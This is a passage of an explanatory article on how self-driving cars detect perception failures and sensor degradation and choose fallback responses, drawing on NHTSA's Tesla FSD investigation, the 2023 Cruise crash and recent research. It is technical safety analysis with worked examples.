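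*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) directly supports the objection. Its method learns from data how far perception tends to be wrong and uses this to correct perception's output while the car drives. In 54 simulated scenarios, the car always stayed safe with perfect perception, but with the real perception software it collided or left its lane in 45. With the correction, it stayed safe in 33 of those 45. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the learned range, so the safety guarantee no longer applied.

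Using another sensor does not always help either. In the deer test, the radar detected the animal, but the camera and lidar networks both missed it despite using different measurements, presumably because neither had learned to recognize deer.

A monitor trained on different data does better in some conditions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) pairs a standard object detector with DINO, a general vision network trained on unlabeled images. The monitor converts each network's internal features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. A large angle suggests the detector has missed someone.

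The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. In the images that the new monitor accepted as safe, at a false-alarm setting of 5%, the detector found 84.5%. With three other monitoring methods, which check only for unfamiliar patterns in the detector's own features, it found about 65%, barely more than with no monitor. Part of the new monitor's lead probably comes from its training on labelled examples of the detector's misses, which the other three did not have.

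The lead shrank on unfamiliar images, where the objection matters most. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor reached 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best of the three. On sketches, the new monitor did worse than two of them. A car also cannot discard a difficult image as this test does, because the people in it would still be on the road and the car would have to slow down or stop for them.

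A monitor does not always need to recognize what the detector missed. In Tempe, the system tracked an object for more than five seconds, and a check that followed the object's position without classifying it could have shown it moving into the car's lane. The check would still need a sensor that detects the object, but it would not need training data about people who push bicycles across roads at night.

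The Volvo in Tempe had a separately developed automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Running both systems together would also have caused problems, because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed priority rules with Volvo and left the emergency braking on.

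## Detecting that the sensors can no longer see

Fog, dust and low sun come from outside the vehicle, but the vehicle has to detect their effect on its own sensors. A camera in thick fog can pass every electrical check and deliver its images on time, even though a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead doesn't show up in them. Software called a degradation detector estimates how well the sensors are working in the current conditions, so that the vehicle can slow down, warn its driver or stop.

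### Measuring what a camera has lost

One approach measures contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls with distance. In uniform daytime fog,

remaining contrast = original contrast × e^(−βd)

where d is the distance in metres and β describes how thick the fog is. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains, which is roughly 3 ÷ β. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and the software needs a contrast of 5% to detect anything. It can then detect a black car, whose original contrast is close to 100%, from 100 metres away. A grey car that starts at 30% disappears beyond 60 metres.

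The vehicle can estimate β from lane markings because it has a rough distance to each one. If the brightness difference between paint and asphalt halves between 20 and 40 metres ahead, β is about 0.035 and visibility is just under 90 metres. The method does not work when snow covers the markings.

Detecting glare requires a different measurement. Strong light can saturate a camera's pixels, pushing them to their maximum value, so that they hold no information about the scene. A detector can count saturated pixels, but their location matters more than their number. In a camera with 1,280 by 960 pixels and a 50-degree field of view, a car 100 metres ahead covers about 26 by 22 pixels, or one two-thousandth of the image. Glare covering 1% of the image could hide twenty such cars. A low sun also tends to sit just above the road, where distant vehicles appear.

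To detect mud, frost and water drops, developers can train a neural network on images from clean and blocked lenses. Motion helps because a spot of mud stays in the same place in the image while the car drives and the road moves past. But a white lorry alongside can also fill a side camera's view with an unchanging blank surface, so the network may have to wait a few seconds before raising an alarm. It may also fail to recognize a dust storm if its training data contained very few examples.

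The software can also track how far away it first detects objects. If it normally detects oncoming cars at 150 metres but detected the last ten at 60, something has shortened its range. A bend or the crest of a hill has the same effect, so the vehicle needs a map to rule those out. On a road without traffic, it can take these measurements only if the map also includes signs and poles that should come into view at known distances.

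### An empty road or an unseen car

The camera software's list of objects is empty when the road is clear, and it is also empty when the software cannot detect the car ahead. If p is the probability that a car is there and m is the share of cars the software misses, the probability that a car is there despite an empty list is

p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a car within 100 metres 10% of the time. In clear weather the software misses 1 car in 1,000, so an empty list of detected cars lowers the probability that one is there from 10% to about 0.01%. In heavy glare the software misses 95% of cars, so an empty list lowers the probability only to 9.5% and gives the planner almost no information.

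A planner that receives only a list of detected objects will treat a road hidden by fog as clear and may accelerate. Perception software can prevent this by dividing the space ahead into free, occupied and unknown. It marks space as free only where the camera has recorded road surface, such as markings or the texture of asphalt. In fog, it marks the distant road as unknown, and the planner can choose a speed at which the car can stop within the free space. The car will sometimes slow down needlessly, because the software can also mark a smooth, featureless stretch of new asphalt as unknown.

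The learned monitors in the previous section may flag such an image as unusual, but they cannot detect a car if the image contains no trace of it.

### What a second type of sensor adds

A radar or lidar can reveal that a camera is missing objects, unless the same weather has impaired it too. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar because its droplets scatter visible and infrared light. The droplets are mostly around a hundredth of a millimetre across, much larger than the wavelengths of either kind of light. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost undisturbed.

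Lidar has a further disadvantage because its light must cross the fog twice. If visibility is 100 metres and the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, the reflection from a car 50 metres away returns at 5% of its clear-air strength, and from 100 metres at about 0.25%.

The table gives general tendencies, and individual products differ.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
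| Low sun ahead | Severe loss | Little loss, unless the sun shines straight into the sensor | No loss |
| Darkness | Some loss | No loss | No loss |
| Thick fog or dust | Severe loss | Severe loss | Little loss |
| Heavy rain | Some loss | Some loss | Little loss |
| Wet snow stuck to the sensor | Severe loss | Severe loss | Some loss, severe if thick |

Lidar is therefore a good backup against glare but a poor one against fog. Radar helps with both, but ordinary car radar measures direction coarsely, and many systems ignore stationary reflections because bridges, signs and manhole covers produce so many of them. The camera and radar can then both miss a stopped car in fog, because too little light from the car reaches the camera and the radar software filters out its reflection. High-resolution radar reduces this problem by distinguishing the car from a bridge above it.

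Radar can check a camera more easily than it can replace one. If the radar tracks three moving cars in a row that the camera should have detected but did not, the camera has probably lost range. But when there is no traffic, both sensors detect nothing, so the comparison gives no warning.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detector through a software update. NHTSA opened an investigation of that detector (PE24031) in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the upgrade as a step required before the agency can pursue a recall.

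NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

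Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it require different checks. A car that the software was tracking a moment ago cannot vanish from its lane, so its disappearance is evidence of a camera problem. If the software never detected the car, there is no disappearance to notice, and only a measurement of the image or another sensor can help.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. This is weak support for the update, since those three crashes might still have happened and Tesla did not suggest that it would have changed the other six. A second summary with the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026),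 opened the engineering analysis. It extends the agency's concern to the updated detector and adds six more recent incidents that may be related. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also gives no crash rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a rate for poor visibility would require the miles driven in fog, dust and glare. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. For example, Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of one response, so the agency published no version of it (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, NHTSA, 2025).

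In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. For two versions of the detector software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or airborne dust.

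NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

Frequent false alerts could be one reason to soften a warning, though Tesla's reason is not public. Suppose glare or fog seriously impairs the cameras in 1 minute out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alert in 1% of the others. Fewer than one alert in ten would then be real, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the chime. A quieter alert would annoy them less but make the real alerts easier to miss.

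Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on crash data, driver alerts and the effort to reduce false braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In an August 2025 post, reproduced in Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*, he called the problem "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had switched off its radars to increase safety. He also objects to the cost of extra sensors. On an April 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025),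 he estimated that a Tesla costs about a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo vehicle and blamed Waymo's "expensive sensor suite" for the difference.

Contention between sensors is difficult to resolve. If the radar detects an object and the camera doesn't, a car that always trusts the radar will brake for bridges, while one that always trusts the camera gains nothing from having radar. The car can instead choose which sensor to trust based on the conditions. When a degradation detector finds that glare has saturated the part of the image where the radar detects an object, the camera's failure to detect it is very weak evidence that nothing is there, so the car should trust the radar. If the day is clear and the camera has a sharp image of an empty lane, the car should trust the camera. Removing the radar ends the disagreement but doesn't show which sensor was right.

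Musk also wrote in his post that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors disagreed. Waymo has since run driverless cars on freeways, and its filing on the construction-zone recall did not list disagreement between sensors as a cause. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, defends lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions".

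Musk's position is narrower than the post suggests. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

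In its letter, NHTSA also asks for the material underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, since the document is not public.

For glare, Tesla said on the same earnings call that it had a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA summarized as a claim to eliminate the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. That could help considerably, because a raw measurement with 4,096 brightness levels can preserve differences that disappear when processing reduces them to 256. Raw measurements could not recover detail from pixels that had already reached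 their physical maximum, and they would help much less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and in its July letter the agency asked whether photon counting would have helped in each crash.

### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a driver-assistance system loses its vision while the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary car. The times below are assumed for a driver who has stopped paying close attention.

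| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detector confirms the loss of vision | 1 s | 30 m |
| Driver looks up, understands and brakes | 4 s | 120 m |
| Car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 9.3 s | 214 m |

If the fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a driver who waits until the stationary car appears will hit it, because their own vehicle covers those 100 metres in 3.3 seconds, before they have touched the brake. An alert one second before impact, the kind of timing NHTSA's phrase "immediately before" suggests, would come 30 metres from the obstacle, too late to help this driver.

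A car needs less distance to avoid hitting moving traffic. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap closes at only 10 metres per second. It shrinks by 50 metres during the five seconds of detection and takeover, and by about another 7 metres while the following car slows to match the other's speed, so 100 metres is enough.

An attentive driver may not need the alert, because fog is visible through the windscreen. But Tesla has posted that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA asks whether statements like this imply more ability than the system has. A driver who believes the statement has little reason to take over in fog. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla with a related concern that a planned function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Four seconds could be far too short for a drowsy driver.

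The vehicle can gain time by detecting the fog before entering it. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obscured area after it comes into view. If a bank of fog is visible from 300 metres, a detector that recognizes it at once gives the driver ten more seconds at this speed than one that reacts only when its own image has deteriorated. Glare is partly predictable too, because the vehicle can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and the map shows when a bend will turn it towards the light.

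Handing control to the driver also helps more in some conditions than in others. In glare, a driver can lower the sun visor and may see a car that the camera cannot detect. In thick fog, the driver sees little better than the camera, so the most useful response, for the driver or the vehicle, is to slow down.

### When there is no driver to warn

A driverless car can react faster than a distracted human, so it can drive faster at the same visible range. The next table gives the highest speed from which a car could stop for a stationary object at the edge of that range. It assumes braking at 7 m/s², with a delay of 5 seconds for the driver in the example above and half a second for a car that brakes by itself.

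| Range at which the system detects objects | With a 5-second handover | Braking by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 58 km/h | 123 km/h |
| 50 m | 32 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 25 m | 17 km/h | 56 km/h |

The higher speeds are safe only if the car estimates its own range correctly. If the detector puts the range at 100 metres when it is 50, a car driving at 123 km/h would still be moving at about 95 km/h when it hit the object. A missed degradation leads directly to a wrong speed in a driverless car, whereas a human driver loses a warning that an attentive person might not have needed.

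The car also needs to sense some of its surroundings while it slows down and finds a place to stop. Radar can still track the vehicle ahead when fog or glare has disabled the cameras. A car with only cameras has to rely on those that still work, and thick fog impairs all of them.

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, separate from its degradation case. The degradation case covers only FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), so it does not examine how the driverless version performs when its cameras are blinded.

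## What the vehicle does after it detects a failure

Detecting a failure prevents a crash only if the vehicle responds well. A car with a failing sensor could drive on slowly, pull over or stop where it is, and any of these could be the safest or the most dangerous choice, depending on the road.

### Five responses

The table lists the main responses, starting with the one that needs the most working equipment.

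| Response | What the vehicle must still be able to do | What it assumes about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | Drive normally, but with less in reserve, for example without a backup computer | The rest of the route stays within the tighter limits |
| Pull over | Detect what is beside it, steer, and keep moving for some distance | There is a safe place within reach, and the way to it is clear |
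| Stop in lane | Follow the lane for a few seconds while braking | Drivers behind have time to notice a stopped car |
| Brake hard | Brake, and hold its course for a second or two | Continuing is more dangerous than a possible rear-end collision |
| Cut out | Nothing | The car is standing still, or a person is ready to take over |

Hard braking is the fallback when a car can't complete a gentle stop, because it takes less time. A car that has lost its cameras may be able to follow its last planned path for two seconds but not for six. If the driving system shuts off, the steering and brakes receive no commands. This is harmless in a parked car, but a moving car keeps moving, as in the Pony.ai shutdown.

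Cruise, a robotaxi company that was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), used a similar scale of five "degraded states", which it listed in an engineering report filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). In state 1, the car has a harmless fault and keeps working until the end of its shift. In state 2, it finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair. In state 3, it pulls over to the side of the road. In state 4, it has lost part of its main driving system, so a secondary system slows it gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections. In state 5, it has lost the main system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

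Cruise ranked these states by how much driving ability the car had left. The ranking includes very little about the road, so a car in state 5 would stop in its lane whether it was on an empty side street or just past a bend on a fast road.

### What the fault and the road each determine

The safest response depends on what the car can still do after the fault and on the road it is using. For example, a following driver can avoid a stopped car much more easily in a city than on a motorway. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to the engineering report filed by Cruise. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds, a car travelling at 40 km/h can stop in about 37 metres, while a lorry travelling at 105 km/h, with weaker brakes, needs nearly 160 metres.

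The next table uses invented figures to compare stopping in the lane for 20 minutes to wait for a crew with driving 2 kilometres to a safe place. The crash risk while stopped is one in a million per minute on a quiet street and one in 10,000 per minute on a motorway. The crash risk while driving is one in a million per kilometre with a minor fault and one in 10,000 per kilometre with a serious fault.

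| Crashes per million such events | Quiet street | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane and wait | 20 | 2,000 |
| Drive on with a minor fault | 2 | 2 |
| Drive on with a serious fault | 200 | 200 |

Under these assumptions, stopping is better than driving on only when the fault is serious and the street is quiet. A car that mistook a serious fault for a minor one on a quiet street would drive on, and a car that applied the rule for quiet streets to a serious fault on a motorway would stop. Either mistake would make the risk ten times higher than necessary. The car therefore needs accurate internal monitoring to judge the fault and accurate external monitoring to judge the road.

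Some responses rule out others. A car that loses its motor at 100 km/h can coast for several hundred metres, which may be enough to reach the hard shoulder, but it can't get there once it has stopped in its lane. Slowing down a little keeps most other responses available, so it is a sensible first step while the car is still diagnosing the failure.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car with no passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe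 injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The table lists the main events, timed from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
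| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
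| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | It enters a degraded state because of a mismatch in wheel rotation | Not given |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on | 0 |

The Cruise car's software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. Within a second after the impact, the software began to lose track of her. When the Cruise car braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the space ahead.

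After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where the impact was. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would make an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe, so the car would move to the outermost lane and stop, away from traffic.

The collision software calculated the point of impact from the pedestrian's tracked position just before the collision. By then, she was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the impact as a side collision. The uncertainty in her classification did not affect this result, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

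The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped. It should have stayed there even after a side collision, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a valid stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to find a better one.

### A stop for the wrong reason

The Cruise robotaxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because it wrongly diagnosed a fault in itself. A diagnostic found that the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others and reported a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was ...* (2024). But the wheel was on top of her leg. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the wheel was spinning, but a Chevrolet Bolt powers only its front wheels, so her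 leg may instead have been holding the rear wheel back. Either would make its speed differ from that of the other wheels.

Without this false diagnosis, the car could have kept moving for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet.

The diagnostic detected a real symptom but misidentified an outside event as a broken part, so this should not count as a success for internal monitoring. If Cruise's engineers had made the car better at tolerating sensor faults, for example by estimating the missing wheel speed from the other three wheels, it might have dragged the pedestrian farther. An improvement meant to handle one fault can remove accidental protection against a different problem.

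The diagnosis was also very unlikely to be correct so soon after a collision. Suppose a wheel-speed sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that it fails by coincidence in the six seconds after a collision is about 1 in 60 million. If even 1 in 1,000 collisions with a pedestrian leaves the person trapped under the car, a trapped person is 60,000 times as likely as a coincidental sensor fault. This ratio is too high because a collision can damage a sensor or its wiring, but possible crash damage is also a reason for the car to stay where it is.

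Two seconds before the degraded state, the car's traction control had also reacted as the pedestrian's body resisted its movement. A camera on the left side could see her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. A diagnostic that combined these signs with the recent collision could have found the right cause. A simpler rule would also have worked: after hitting something that might be a person, the car treats any unexplained resistance as a sign that someone is underneath.

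Exponent wrote that the degraded state triggered an "immediate stop", but the car took three more seconds to come to rest. Braking firmly from 7.7 mph takes about half a second. Koopman concludes that the car was slowing gradually, as Cruise's ladder prescribed for state 4. Slowing gradually is reasonable when the driving system is damaged, because it gives other drivers more warning, but every extra metre can further injure a person under the wheels. The wrong diagnosis therefore stopped the car early but made it brake too gradually.

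### What Exponent and Koopman concluded

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Internal monitoring seems to have worked normally earlier that day, when the car requested recalibration of a camera and a crew completed it before noon. The car was not in a degraded state just before the collision. Exponent named the car's mistaken finding that it had been in a side collision as the root cause of the dragging, and the mislabelled map as a contributing factor.

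No parts were broken, which Koopman takes as a reminder that engineers must also deal with functional insufficiencies. The map is a partial exception, because a second car with a correct map would probably have stayed where it was. But Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable, so a car must respond safely to a collision even when its map is wrong.

The two analyses differ more over the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Koopman replies that the car had enough time. Exponent's own calculation partly supports him, since it shows that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have prevented any contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that reacted only to her landing would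 have had no time to detect her. But braking when the Nissan hit her would have left about two seconds to spare.

Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up while she was crossing its lane. Its speed more than doubled in those 2.6 seconds because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule on approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, which calls for drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect the person. She did clear the lane as predicted, but the extra speed left less time to react to what happened next.

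The sources largely agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car must locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

He also thinks the car should have waited for remote assistance from staff in an operations centre, who can look through a vehicle's cameras and advise it. The centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. One operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. Even a 20-second pause would have given them a chance to keep the car still. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency workers at the scene used the car's connection to ask the operators not to move it.

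Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both worked for Cruise, and the published version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends treating both reports as the most favourable account the company could give. The reports' criticisms of Cruise are therefore more convincing than their conclusion that the first collision may have been unavoidable.

### What became of Cruise

The operators' information was slow to reach Cruise's engineers. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, when an engineer identified it from the operations centre's data. Later that morning, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators, in some cases over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find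 that anyone had set out to mislead them.

Engineers and safety staff also asked on 3 October whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they could better detect people underneath them. Vogt and another executive decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

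GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and combine Cruise's technical team with its own, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The Robot Report says GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The company turned to driver assistance, including its hands-free Super Cruise system.

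### Stopped in a live lane

Stopping on a fast road can be dangerous. In each of two fatal crashes in October 2025, another vehicle hit a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that was stopped in a freeway lane.

At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a Tesla was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped the back of the car and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*.

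The other crash happened in clear weather just after 3 am on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford pickup hit the Tesla squarely from behind and killed the Tesla driver (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

News reports at the time did not mention driver assistance in either crash. Electrek later matched both to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. It matched the Florida crash by place, car model, month and time. Tesla's entries for both cars list the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph.

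The published record does not give the cause of either stop. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted as confidential business information its description of each crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or the more advanced FSD (Supervised).

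Electrek suggests phantom braking as the cause but accepts that a driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep, in which case the system may have stopped the cars because nobody was responding.

Phantom braking would be a false alarm in external monitoring, but if the drivers were unresponsive, the system may have detected a real problem and then stopped the car in a dangerous place. A complete stop would be far more severe than the phantom braking that NHTSA investigated, and would probably also require a driver who did not intervene. An unresponsive driver is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but this is not evidence that either driver was asleep or ill.

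The records also don't show how long either car had been stopped, which affects which response would have been safer. A car hit two seconds after stopping could have been safer if it had braked less. If it had been there for two minutes, it might have had time to move to the shoulder, if its system could change lanes without a driver's help.

The record is still incomplete. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further US crashes whose federal records are still redacted. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports crashes that involve driver assistance.

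### Choosing a response by predicting its outcome

A vehicle can choose between responses by predicting the result of each. Tsai and Hariri (2026) developed part of such a method in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Runtime assurance means checking a command while the vehicle operates and replacing it with a safer one if necessary. Most such systems check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Their framework also checks whether the vehicle can still complete its trip.

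They define a trip by four things: the checkpoints the car must pass, its goal, the areas it must avoid, and how much fuel it has left. A state of the vehicle counts as safe if the car is far enough from other vehicles, has enough time before any possible collision, and is far enough from the edge of the road. It counts as feasible if the car can still complete the trip within its limits. The monitor simulates each command for a number of steps, H, and applies the rule

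accept the command only if every predicted state from step 1 to step H is both safe and feasible

If any predicted state breaks the rule, the monitor rejects the command, and the car slows down and follows its lane. Otherwise, the monitor accepts the command. It does not choose between several kinds of stop.

Tsai and Hariri tested the method in a simplified traffic simulator by injecting faulty commands, such as one that would make the vehicle skip a checkpoint or enter a forbidden area. They ran 108 drives with each type of monitor.

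| Monitor | Trips completed | Trip-ending faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Checks the current state of the trip | 44% | 41% |
| Predicts safety only | 48% | 0% |
| Predicts safety and feasibility | 73% | 59% |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults, but it often reacted too late to save the trip, so the vehicle completed no more trips than it did without a monitor. The number of steps predicted ahead mattered for the same reason. The full method completed just over half of the trips when it predicted one or two steps ahead and 72% when it predicted four. With four steps, it also switched to its fallback about a third as often. Predicting more than four steps ahead made almost no difference.

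The fallback, slowing down in the same lane, had already started in all 30 drives that failed with the full method, and 24 of those involved an ordinary safety failure, such as getting too close to another vehicle. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down was apparently not enough, so a better response would have helped more than a better detector.

Engineers could extend the method by giving the monitor a list of possible responses to test. The internal monitors would remove any response the car can no longer perform. The areas to avoid could include places where a car should not stop, such as intersections and motorway lanes. The simulation would also have to continue after the car stops, because otherwise a stop in the fast lane would look as good as one in a car park.

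The method would also need to allow for a wrong diagnosis, since a prediction that starts from a mistaken picture of the street will approve the wrong command. A common way to do this is to weigh each response by the probability of each possible cause:

expected harm = sum of (probability of each cause × harm of the response if that cause is true)

After the initial impact in the Cruise crash, the car could stay still or pull over. If, for illustration, dragging a person does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, pulling over would make sense only if the car were more than 99.9% sure that nobody was underneath. It could not have been that sure after losing track of a pedestrian and hitting an unidentified object.

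Tsai and Hariri used a simple simulation with faults in the commands, not in the sensors or brakes, so their results do not show how well a real car could predict the outcome of a stop. That would require data on how often other drivers hit stopped vehicles on each kind of road, which is harder to collect than data from simulated drives.

### Should a vehicle stop by default?

Stopping has advantages as a default. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and it needs little working equipment to stay where it is. Engineers can verify a simple stop more easily than a search for a safe place. If the car can't identify the fault, any further movement may rely on faulty equipment. The Cruise crash supports this argument, because the car's worst error was moving again.

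Stopping can still be dangerous because other vehicles keep moving. Koopman calls the minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement", since the stop does not have to be the safest one available. Both Teslas were stationary, and both drivers died because the traffic around them was still moving.

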